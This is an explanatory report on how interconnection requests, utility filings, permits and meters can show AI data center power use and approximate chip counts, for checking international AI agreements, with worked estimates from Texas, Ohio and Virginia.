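# Grid records, utility filings and treaty-installed meters as evidence of AI data center power use

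## What a power reading says about an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the servers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The servers' specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), turn electricity into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to remove. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research organization Epoch AI based on estimates from public evidence, the largest operating site in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

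States worried about advanced AI might agree to limit how much AI computing each of them builds or uses. They would then want a way to check on one another, and electricity use is an obvious thing to measure because the chips can't run without it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include energy monitoring among ten possible methods. They argue that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data center should give an approximate count of the operations its chips perform, but that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

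How coarse this evidence is depends mostly on what the megawatts refer to. For example, the New Carlisle figure is the most power the campus's computing equipment could draw, excluding cooling, whereas the San Diego figure is the city's actual draw, averaged over time.

### Power, energy and the facility boundary

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. A cap on hardware is close to a cap on power. A cap on the size of a single training run is closer to a cap on energy, since half as many chips running for twice as long use about the same amount of energy.

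Facility power is all the electricity a data center draws at a given moment, including cooling and losses. IT power is the part that reaches servers, storage and network equipment. Engineers relate the two through power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy over some period. At a PUE of 1.25, the site uses 1.25 MWh for every MWh that reaches the IT equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 for American facilities serving AI equipment, against 1.45 for American data centers as a whole.

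An annual PUE averages out the hot afternoons when chillers use the most power, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses peak PUE, the same ratio at maximum power. Its default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. A 100 MW facility has 83 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 71 MW at 1.4.

The ratio also doesn't cleanly separate IT power from cooling power. NVIDIA's AI servers contain their own fans, and a meter at the server's plug counts those fans as IT power (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*).

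### Capacity and actual draw

A site's size in megawatts can refer to several figures, which can differ by a factor of two. The largest is usually the contracted capacity, the maximum that the utility or grid operator has agreed to supply. It includes design margins and generally begins as an interconnection request, an application to connect a new load of a stated size. Nameplate capacity is the computing load that the building's electrical equipment can serve. The highest draw the site ever reaches is lower still, followed by the average draw over a year.

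Load factor is average draw divided by peak draw. Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Headlines*, put it at 80 to 90 percent for data centers and 30 to 40 percent for homes. CloudHQ, a data center company, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about 50 percent of their interconnection capacity, but they describe that figure as poorly documented.

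A data center can have a high load factor while using only half its contracted capacity, because load factor is average draw divided by the highest draw, not by contracted capacity. For example, a site with 200 MW of contracted capacity, a highest draw of 120 MW and an average draw of 100 MW has a load factor of 83 percent, but its average draw is 50 percent of contracted capacity. Applying an 85 percent load factor to the 200 MW in a filing would overestimate the site's consumption by 70 percent. The same error is possible at national scale. Smith and colleagues project that data centers in the United States will use 649 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average draw of 74 gigawatts. Because they assume 50 percent use, this corresponds to 148 gigawatts of interconnection capacity.

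A third ratio, IT power utilization, may become easier to find in official data. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026) defines it as average annual IT power divided by maximum potential IT power, and reports that it is being considered for regulations including draft French tax rules and European Union design requirements for servers.

Servers inside the building also tend to draw less than their capacity. A manufacturer gives each server a rated power, the most it should ever draw. NVIDIA rates its DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, at 10.2 kilowatts (kW). In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered one such eight-chip server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. Its draw peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18 percent under the rating, with the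 GPUs close to full use. Newkirk and colleagues then combined those measurements with published benchmark runs on clusters of similar servers. Average draw never exceeded 76 percent of the rating, even for heavy workloads, and estimates that relied on the rating were off by 27 to 37 percent.

This evidence covers only one laboratory machine and one company's benchmark submissions, all from a single chip generation, but it agrees in direction with ordinary practice. According to the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory body, planners commonly estimate real draw by cutting the combined nameplate power of their equipment by 25 to 50 percent, partly because different workloads rarely peak together. This practice suits large AI training clusters less well, and the institute singles them out for extreme behavior.

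### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts between chips and power with one line of arithmetic:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip is the server's rated power divided by the number of chips in it, so it includes each chip's share of the power for processors, memory and fans. The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that link them. Epoch AI based this factor on expert advice and the reference design of a newer NVIDIA system, the GB200 NVL72. It applies the same factor to every type of chip, so the figure is approximate for an H100 site.

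A facility that can draw 100 MW at full load, with a peak PUE of 1.25, has 80 MW of IT power. An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip, and multiplying by 1.14 raises that to about 1.45 kW. The site can therefore power about 55,000 H100s. GPUs account for about 41 percent of facility power in Epoch AI's breakdown for GB200 systems, which multiplies a server overhead of 1.53 by the same 1.14 and by a peak PUE of 1.4 to get 2.44.

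The figure of 55,000 applies if the 100 MW is capacity. If it is a measured draw, the count is higher, because servers run below their rated power and it takes more of them to draw 100 MW. Smith and colleagues model a server's average power as a mix of its operating draw and its idle draw, weighted by how heavily it is used. They assume 80 percent utilization for training and, by 2030, 20 percent for inference (answering users' queries), with idle servers drawing 20 percent of their rated power. Some industry experts told them that idle draw could reach 50 percent where operators want fast responses. The table applies these assumptions to the example, using Newkirk and colleagues' 76 percent as the operating draw and assuming that cooling and network power rise and fall with the servers' power.

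| What "100 MW" refers to | Server draw as share of rating | H100s implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity, with every server at its rating | 100% | 55,000 |
| Draw during heavy training | 76% | 72,000 |
| Yearly average, training | 65% | 85,000 |
| Yearly average, inference, idle servers at 50% | 55% | 100,000 |
| Yearly average, inference, idle servers at 20% | 31% | 176,000 |

Dividing an average power reading by the rated draw per H100 gives the fewest H100s that could account for it, and the true number may be up to three times higher. A peak reading alongside the average would narrow the range a lot, since 176,000 H100s all working at once would need more than 200 MW.

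All of this assumes that the verifier knows which chips are inside. To compare sites with different hardware, Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips needed to match a site's theoretical peak of 8-bit operations per second (1.979 quadrillion per H100). Its *Google Omaha* (2026) gives 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power for a site where Google runs its own chips, called TPUs. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 81,000 on 170 MW for a site in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei's Ascend chips. The Omaha site therefore has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the Huawei site about 476, a ratio of nearly 1.8. The H100 site in the worked example has about 690.

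Computing per megawatt varies even more within the Omaha site. Epoch AI estimates that the first building, operational in April 2024, had 40,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW. The third, estimated to be operational from the end of June 2026, added 111,000 on another 79 MW. A cap in megawatts would therefore allow more computing with every chip generation, and it would constrain a country with less efficient chips more.

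These are estimates, and Epoch AI inferred the chip types at Omaha largely from what Google probably owned at the time. It reports that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An error in the power estimate would mostly carry through to the chip count, so the ratio between the two sites depends mainly on whether the chip types are right.

### Declared and undeclared sites

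Wasil and colleagues separate two kinds of violation: data centers that break the agreed rules on size or location, and forbidden training runs at known data centers. For electricity, it is more useful to separate sites by whether the verifier knows where to look. Declared sites are those whose existence and size a party has reported under an agreement, and undeclared sites are those it has not reported.

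At a declared site, a verifier can check the declaration against the meter. Suppose a party declares 40,000 H100s in a building with a peak PUE of 1.25. At their full rating they would account for about 73 MW, so a reading of 100 MW means that something else is running there. A reading of 60 MW is much weaker evidence, since it fits both the declaration and a larger number of chips running lightly. A power reading can therefore reveal an excess but can't establish compliance on its own. Inspectors with access to the building could remove much of this uncertainty by counting servers and measuring the PUE themselves.

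Finding an undeclared site depends much more on broad coverage than on precise power readings. The loads may also be small. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state could spread a forbidden training run over many data centers of perhaps 5,000 chips each. By the formula above, 5,000 H100s need about 7 MW of IT power, or 9 MW for the facility. Epoch AI tracks sites that will have roughly 100 MW or more of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent), and few of the owners in that database are trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues note that a state trying to hide a data center could put it inside a power plant.

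Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should mainly track AI chips through their supply chain, where few companies make them, and should not count on detecting secret data centers. They would still monitor data centers, but give this less weight. Their case seems strong for undeclared sites, at least small ones. It is weaker as an argument against monitoring power at declared sites, where a meter is a fairly cheap way to check the chip count a party has already supplied.

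### What to ask of each source

Evidence about power comes from filings, permits, grid sensors and meters, and the same four questions help in judging any of it.

An interconnection request records a data center's planned power use, installed cooling equipment is evidence of its capacity, and a meter records its actual draw. Plans can become outdated. Epoch AI notes that construction paused on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, while the permits for such projects stay on file.

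Sources of evidence on power use differ in how often they are updated. Newkirk and colleagues' data contain server power readings taken every two seconds in one case and every five minutes in the other. The most recent satellite image behind Epoch AI's September 2026 page on Omaha was from May. Wasil and colleagues want a warning to arrive before a violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and a yearly total may well come too late for that.

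Anyone can read a public permit online, but the utility and the customer hold the readings of a revenue meter, the certified meter used for billing. Wasil and colleagues assume that a foreign government might have to get grid data by espionage. This is one reason they class energy monitoring under national technical means, the ways of checking another state's compliance without entering its territory.

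Who could falsify a power reading depends on who is hiding the load. A company hiding load from its own government has to deceive a utility that wants to be paid for every megawatt-hour. But when a government is hiding load from another government, it may own the utility, as China owns State Grid, which runs the network in most of the country.

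## Interconnection requests and load forecasts

A developer who wants grid power for a data center has to ask for it years before the chips arrive, so an interconnection request is often the earliest record of a planned site. In most of the United States, the request is handled by the local utility, which owns the wires and signs the contracts, and a regional grid operator, which checks whether the wider network can carry the load. Both use the requests to build load forecasts, their estimates of future demand.

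### From inquiry to full load

The steps differ by state. Virginia is a useful example because its main utility, Dominion Energy, serves the world's largest data center market. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, described the utility's process in a letter to PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for a region that includes Chicago and much of the East Coast.

A developer first secures a site and draws up an engineered site plan, then signs an engineering letter of authorization and pays a $250,000 deposit. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months studying what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and roughly when power could arrive. The developer can still withdraw after receiving the results.

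A developer who goes ahead has 90 days to request a construction letter of authorization and another 90 days to sign it. By signing, the developer agrees to repay Dominion's spending if the developer cancels, and to pay deposits on equipment with long delivery times. Dominion refunds those deposits when the site receives power, typically three years after the order. Dominion won't install a meter until the developer has also signed an electric service agreement, which fixes the contracted capacity and the collateral. By these figures, it takes roughly four years to go from the engineering letter to first power. The site's power use then rises as the customer fills the buildings with servers.

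The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, must also give a large site final approval before the site can draw power.

Almost none of this paperwork is public for a given site. Dominion reports the total capacity under each type of contract, and ERCOT reports totals by stage of review. ERCOT's totals are the only public record of the Texas queue, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous website that turns ERCOT's slides into a dataset. Outsiders usually can't tell which sites the megawatts belong to unless a developer announces its project or a utility files the contract with a state commission.

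### Why requests overstate later draw

The same project can sit in several queues. Technology companies apply at several locations and plan to build at whichever turns out best, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. Each utility counts the application at full size, so adding up the queues counts the project more than once. Other developers apply before they have a customer or financing, because a place in the queue is cheap and may become valuable. Dominion's first deposit for a 1,000 MW site works out to $250 per megawatt.

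Projects that get built also draw less power than their developers requested, at least for some years. A campus may take several years to fill, and its contracted capacity includes design margins.

Load forecasts can further inflate expected demand. A 2023 Texas law requires the state's utility commission to consider load without a signed agreement when it assesses the need for new transmission lines, and ERCOT's planning rules now accept a letter from a utility officer as support for such load. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) reported in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* that the number of loads supported by these letters rose from 92 to 281 in a year. Over the same year, the utilities' forecast of data center growth by 2030 rose from about 30 to 78 gigawatts (GW). By April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032 had reached 368 GW, when its record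 peak was 85.5 GW (The Texas Tribune, 2026). ERCOT said the forecast was higher than the growth it expected.

### How much of a queue gets built

Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, put the Texas queue at about 474 GW as of June 2026, with data centers making up roughly 90 percent. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the same total for August. Most of it is at a very early stage. When the total stood at 445.8 GW in April, ERCOT (2026) divided it up as follows:

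- 321 GW had no studies submitted
- 93.7 GW was under ERCOT's review
- 22 GW had met the planning requirements
- 3.2 GW had approval to energize but was not operating
- 5.9 GW was energized

Only 1.3 percent of the queue was energized, but that doesn't show how much of it will eventually be built. The queue has grown more than elevenfold since 2022, and most of the requests are too recent for anyone to have built the sites.

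Sites whose start dates have passed provide a better test. Vegas and colleagues found that data centers due to start between 2022 and 2024 reached 49.8 percent of the load they had requested, and that new large loads of all types started about 220 days late on average. Of the load due in 2024 from projects backed only by an officer's letter, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* multiplies the 49.8 and 55.4 percent rates, so a 100 MW data center with an officer's letter counts as 27.6 MW, while one with a signed contract counts in full. To be conservative in forecasting its own fee income, ERCOT counted only 20 percent of the energy from officer-letter loads and assumed a one-year delay.

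These rates are rough. Some of the sites were probably still ramping up when ERCOT measured them, and data centers may appear in both groups, so multiplying the rates may count one shortfall twice. Both problems would make the discount too large. But ERCOT measured projects far enough along to have a start date, so the rates are too high for a request that has just entered the queue.

More recent data give a similar figure. In May 2026, ERCOT had approved 9,062 MW of large loads to energize and observed a peak of 4,145 MW, or 46 percent of the approved amount (ERCOT 2026). The peak is "non-simultaneous", meaning that ERCOT added up each site's own highest draw that month, so the sites' combined draw at any one moment was probably lower.

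In mid-2025, 50 customers were asking AEP Ohio for 30 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The utility's total peak load is 8 to 10.5 GW. In July 2025 PUCO (2025), Ohio's utility commission, ordered a special tariff that requires data center developers to pay for a load study, accept a minimum monthly bill based on their contract or past usage, and pay a fee if they leave early. After the order, developers asked for studies of only 13,023 MW at 36 sites, and by February 2026 they had signed agreements for 5,642 MW, as New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reported. The signed agreements equal 19 percent of the original 30 GW.

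AEP Ohio credits the tariff with filtering out speculative projects, while critics say the utility had overstated demand in the first place, and both could be right. In September 2025, AEP (2025) multiplied the 13.0 GW of study requests by the tariff's 85 percent minimum and gave PJM the result, 11.1 GW, for its forecast. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argued that AEP's figures were still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The signed total was about half of the 11.1 GW, but some of the missing projects may have been real and gone to other states or decided to generate their own power.

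Dominion's figures are the easiest to misread. Its contracted data center capacity rose from 47 GW in July 2025 to 53.8 GW by mid-2026. *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale* (Tucker, 2026) called the 53.8 GW Dominion's "total demand from data centers", but data centers drew about 4 GW at the system's 2025 peak. Of the 47 GW contracted in July 2025, 30.1 GW was under engineering letters, which don't oblige anyone to build. Another 7.1 GW was under construction letters and 9.8 GW under service agreements.

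It's fairer to compare metered demand with service agreements alone. Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) shows 8,115 MW under service agreements for 2024. Billing demand, the peak figure used for billing, was 3,584 MW, or 44 percent of that amount, which is close to both Texas figures. Dominion bases its forecast mainly on meter readings since 2013 and uses the contracts as a check. It expects 16.6 GW of data center demand in 2046, slightly less than the capacity its customers had already committed to by July 2025.

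### A 1,000 MW request, worked through

Applying these rates to a request for 1,000 MW gives an estimate of the peak draw. The estimate depends mostly on how far the request has progressed.

| Stage of the request | Rates applied | Average peak draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the queue, no paid study | 19% sign (AEP Ohio), then 44–50% of contract | 80–95 MW |
| Utility officer's letter, no contract | 55.4% × 49.8% (ERCOT) | 276 MW |
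| Signed service agreement | 44–50% (Dominion, ERCOT) | 440–500 MW |
| Contract fully used | 100% | 1,000 MW |

The low figures are averages over many requests, and hardly any single site will match them. A developer that has only joined the queue will most likely build nothing at that site. If it does build, peak demand will probably be about 440 to 500 MW in the first few years and may rise later. Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, gives a load factor of about 90 percent for data centers in Dominion's territory, so the average draw would be 400 to 450 MW.

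At the earlier rate of 55,000 H100s per 100 MW of capacity, a full 1,000 MW could power 550,000 chips, and a peak of 440 MW implies at least 240,000.

I trust the 44 to 50 percent range more than the 19 percent figure, which comes from one utility that changed its terms while developers were waiting in the queue. But that range may not apply to AI campuses, because the Texas approvals include crypto mines and the Virginia totals include many ordinary data centers. A single AI company that has already bought its chips might also fill a site faster.

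### Rules that change the evidence

Texas Senate Bill 6 covers loads of 75 MW or more. It requires a $100,000 interconnection fee and makes applicants disclose duplicate requests, which should let planners remove some of the double counting. The state commission was still implementing the law in late 2026. On November 5 its staff asked for comments by December 14 on a draft standard agreement for large loads. The agreement would base minimum bills on contracted peak demand, require data on energy use and let ERCOT and commission staff audit what customers report.

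ERCOT has also changed how it studies requests. It used to study them one at a time, and new applications could make a study out of date before it was finished. In June 2026 the commission approved a process called Batch Zero, which studies large projects together. Applicants have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT also planned to check a sample of applicants for purchase orders and for land, construction and end-user agreements.

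In September ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests. It put 66.4 GW in its most advanced tier, called base load, and 127.9 GW in a tier that needs further study, and it excluded 302.2 GW. ERCOT (2026) reported that the commission had already told it to build its adjusted forecast on the base load figure instead of historical realization rates. Using that figure removes the weakest projects, but the remaining ones could still draw less than they requested. If they drew only 49.8 percent of their requests, the share ERCOT measured earlier, the 66.4 GW would become about 33 GW.

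On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and community impact. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to energize. A separate pause on state environmental permits ended in mid-November, but the National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's audit reports were due on December 10. Finished sites can't start while the pause lasts, so Texas realization rates for late 2026 will probably understate what developers would have built.

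On June 18, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. ERCOT isn't among them because its grid is mostly outside FERC's authority. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, describe this region-by-region approach as less than the Trump administration wanted. All six operators have filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) summarizes. The proposals share requirements such as upfront deposits and proof that a project is ready, but they don't create a national standard, and comment periods were still open on December 1.

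PJM's changes may matter most for verification. FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan in October, but PJM still launched a registry on October 12 to which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of power at a single site. PJM's November filing would set the threshold at 50 MW and use the registry as a baseline for current service, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). This list of sites would be far more useful to an inspector than a queue total, if PJM or the U.S. government shared it.

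### What a request proves about a site

An interconnection request is stronger evidence of intent to build when the developer has more to lose by cancelling. A $250,000 study deposit is weak evidence for a project that would cost billions. A signed construction letter is much stronger, because the developer has to repay the utility if it cancels.

The request also gives a location, but if the developer has filed several applications, that location may be only one of the candidates until a service agreement is signed. The date is best read as the earliest the site might start, since the average delay in Texas is 220 days.

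The size is the most power the site can take from the grid under that contract. Developers have much more reason to ask for too much than too little, so the size is more reliable as an upper limit than as a basis for estimating actual draw. The limit doesn't cover power plants on the site, and Texas sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process.

A request doesn't show whether anyone has built the site, which chips are in it or what they are used for. It may not identify the company that will use the computing, since the applicant can be a developer that plans to lease out the building. Requests are mainly useful to inspectors as an early list of places to look. If a party declares a 200 MW data center at a site with a 1,000 MW service agreement, the inspector has a reason to ask about the other 800 MW, although the campus may just still be filling up.

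## Utility, regulator and permit filings in the United States

A data center in the United States generates many filings besides its interconnection request. The utility files contracts and sales figures with state and federal agencies, and the developer applies to local governments for permits and tax breaks. Outsiders can read much of this online, but most of these filings show the data center's capacity rather than how much power it actually draws.

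| Record | What it contains | Finest detail | When it appears | Capacity or draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special contract | Terms for one large customer | Customer, often redacted | Before service starts | Capacity |
| Rate case | Energy use and peak demand behind a utility's prices | Customer class | Every few years | Draw |
| EIA Form 861 | Sales, revenue, customer numbers | Utility, state and class | The following autumn | Draw |
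| Building permit | Floor area, electrical and cooling plant | Building | Before construction | Capacity |
| Air permit | Backup generators, some cooling towers | Single generator | Before installation | Capacity |
| Water permits and bills | Planned or actual water use | Site | Before construction, then at each billing | Either, indirectly |
| Tax abatement agreement | Investment, deadlines, sometimes size | Project | Around the start of construction | Capacity, indirectly |
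| Company report | Whatever the company chooses | Company, sometimes site | Usually yearly | Either |

### Contracts and rate cases

State commissions must approve the prices that investor-owned utilities charge. A large data center often wants terms that the standard price list doesn't cover, so the utility asks the commission to approve a special contract. The contract typically sets the data center's capacity, a minimum bill and a schedule for load growth. A verifier can use the schedule to see how many megawatts the customer expects to need each year, though actual use may differ.

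In a rate case, a utility asks to change its prices for all customers. To divide its costs among customer classes, it must estimate how much energy each class used and added to peak demand. Those estimates come largely from meter data. Where data centers have their own tariff, as new ones do at AEP Ohio, the class figures could come close to measuring their combined power use. Consumer advocates and industrial customers can also join the case and question the utility, which sometimes brings out details missing from the original filing.

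Many cities and cooperatives run their own utilities, and state commissions often have little authority over their prices. A data center that buys power from such a utility may not appear in any commission record.

### Sales by customer class

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, uses Form 861 to collect each utility's annual electricity sales, revenue and number of customers by state. EIA publishes the results the following autumn. Data from a monthly version of the form come out within a few months but cover only a sample of utilities.

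The customer classes are residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so a data center's use is hidden in a commercial or industrial total, as Aldern notes in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*. Growth in those totals can still help an analyst estimate it. A rise of 1 terawatt-hour (TWh) in annual sales equals an average draw of 114 MW. If a small utility's commercial sales jump by that much in the year a data center opens, the data center probably accounts for most of the rise. Aldern cites analyses by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia that link data centers to about 96 percent of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025, but statewide growth doesn't separate one company's campus from another's.

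Researchers who want figures for electricity use at individual sites have to estimate them from capacity. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* describes how a Harvard-led team did this for large American data centers. The team started with 675 candidate sites from a data vendor and confirmed 403 of them with satellite images and building maps. It then multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of the share of capacity that data centers use. The estimates totaled about 82 TWh for the year to April 2025.

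The 403 sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, so at full power they would have used about 141 TWh. The published total therefore implies that they ran at about 58 percent of capacity. The total would have been 70 TWh at 50 percent and 113 TWh at 80 percent.

Virginia provides a rough check on the method. The team estimated that 142 sites there used 21.4 TWh, according to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use* (2026). That equals 15.5 percent of the state's electricity sales in 2024. Dominion, which bills many of these customers, has estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The shares aren't directly comparable because they cover different years and Dominion doesn't serve the whole state. The team also counted only large sites it could verify, and Aldern thinks its figures are probably undercounts.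 The comparison can't separate the effect of missing sites from that of a wrong assumption about load.

### Permits, water and tax agreements

Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the power of each. Applications often include the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and blueprints, according to Epoch AI.

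A permit listing 50 generators of 3 MW each would indicate 150 MW of backup capacity, or 125 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 if the generators can carry the whole site. Operators often install spare generators, which would make this estimate too high. It can also be too low, because backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

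Some air permits also cover cooling towers, which release fine particles along with water droplets. A permit document for Google's Omaha site lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, each 3 gallons per minute counts as one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove about 212 MW. Epoch AI's cooling model gave 210.5 MW, based on an aerial image of seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The match confirms the size of the cooling equipment but is weak evidence of the computing load. Epoch AI estimates only 79 MW of IT power per building at Omaha, and some of the cooling capacity may be spare.

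Building permits cover the structure, its electrical rooms and its cooling plant. Local governments differ in what they put online, and for some sites no permits are available.

Water bills could give a rough measure of a data center's actual average power draw. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removed 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would lose about 3.6 million liters a day. This method works poorly in cool weather, when a site can shed more heat without evaporation, and it doesn't work for sites with air-cooled chillers, which use little water. The data are also hard to collect. When a Texas agency surveyed data centers on their water use, fewer than a third of the companies responded (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*).

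Tax abatement agreements are useful mainly for their dates and owners' names. In a typical agreement, a local government lowers a developer's property taxes in return for a minimum investment by a set date. The investment is difficult to convert into megawatts. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $12 billion of construction and $26 billion of servers and network equipment per gigawatt of IT power. A $1.2 billion commitment would therefore correspond to 100 MW if it covers construction alone, but about 32 MW if it also covers the equipment.

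Companies sometimes publish more than the law requires. The data center developer Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of GPUs at its Abilene site in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted several times about xAI's two Colossus data centers. Operating figures usually cover a whole company. For example, Google's average PUE of 1.09 in 2025 covers all its data centers.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares company announcements with images of two sites, Khazna's Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The study found inconsistencies and concluded that analysts shouldn't rely on permits, official timelines or company publications alone. It drew on Epoch AI's project, so it isn't fully independent of Epoch AI's work.

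### How a single customer stays hidden

A utility or its customer can ask the state commission to treat parts of a contract as trade secrets. The usual argument is that competitors could work out the customer's costs from the power price, or its expansion plans from the load schedule. If the commission agrees, the public version has the numbers blacked out. Commission staff keep the full version, and other parties to the case can often read it after signing a confidentiality agreement. State regulators can therefore see a megawatt figure that is hidden from the public and from a foreign inspector.

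Nondisclosure agreements often take effect early in a project. A developer may ask the utility and local officials to sign one before it tells them which company will use the site. A county can then discuss zoning and tax breaks for the project under a code name. Public-records laws can require the release of some of these documents, but they commonly exempt trade secrets.

Developers also apply through shell companies, which may exist only to own one project, so the permits carry an unfamiliar name. Researchers can sometimes find the parent company through an address, contractor or signature that also appears on another filing. They may still not learn who uses the computers, because AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret, according to Epoch AI.

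Reporting sales by customer class hides individual customers' consumption even when no one has requested confidentiality. Small utilities are a partial exception because Form 861 includes the number of customers in each class. If a utility has only one industrial customer, its industrial sales are that customer's consumption.

### The Texas audit

The audit that Governor Abbott ordered in August led to a public dispute over disclosure. ERCOT sent developers a survey of more than 250 questions. It first said it would publish only combined results and keep individual answers confidential, but later asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By the morning of December 3, the developers of only six projects had indicated they were open to this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to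 publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

ERCOT's Chad Seely told the state commission that developers might worry about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT would ask for the county instead. He said ERCOT would make no other changes and wouldn't let companies choose which answers to release. One commissioner urged the companies to agree to release their answers, arguing that it would help them look like good neighbors before the legislature met. ERCOT plans to publish the answers of consenting companies in January. State regulators won't name the projects that refuse.

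About 95 percent of the projects responded to ERCOT's audit, compared with less than a third of companies in the water survey, probably because projects that ignored the audit could lose access to the grid. Some of the projects that responded are still plans. The public may see only a handful of the answers, and a foreign inspector would need the cooperation of American authorities to use the rest.

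### The federal survey

EIA has authority to collect energy data, but using that authority on individual facilities has led to conflict before. In 2024 it used emergency powers to start a survey of cryptocurrency mines. The survey stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

The agency moved more slowly with data centers. On March 25, 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies, using online surveys in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA 2026). It had identified 196 companies in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data center. The same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged the EIA to require annual reports from all data centers and other large loads.

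The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on April 9 that federal rules required the pilots to be voluntary and that the results wouldn't count as official statistics (EIA, 2026). The questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, PUE and servers, but each facility would get only some of them. EIA planned to run more pilots in at least three other states, finish all the pilots by September 30, and then conduct a mandatory survey. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) criticized the pilots for covering only a fraction of the country's data centers.

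On November 27, EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The agency expects 1,400 responses, each taking about nine hours to prepare, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The first survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026. The proposal does not specify whether companies will have to respond, and public comments close on January 26, 2027. As of late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results from the pilots.

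If companies do have to respond, the form would give EIA annual energy figures for individual facilities across the country. The 1 MW threshold is low enough to include the 5,000-chip sites that concern Scher and Thiergart, which need about 7 MW of IT power each. Under a 2018 confidentiality law, EIA would publish only aggregate results, which would improve national estimates but wouldn't let outsiders check a declared site. An operator could also hide a site by omitting or misreporting it.

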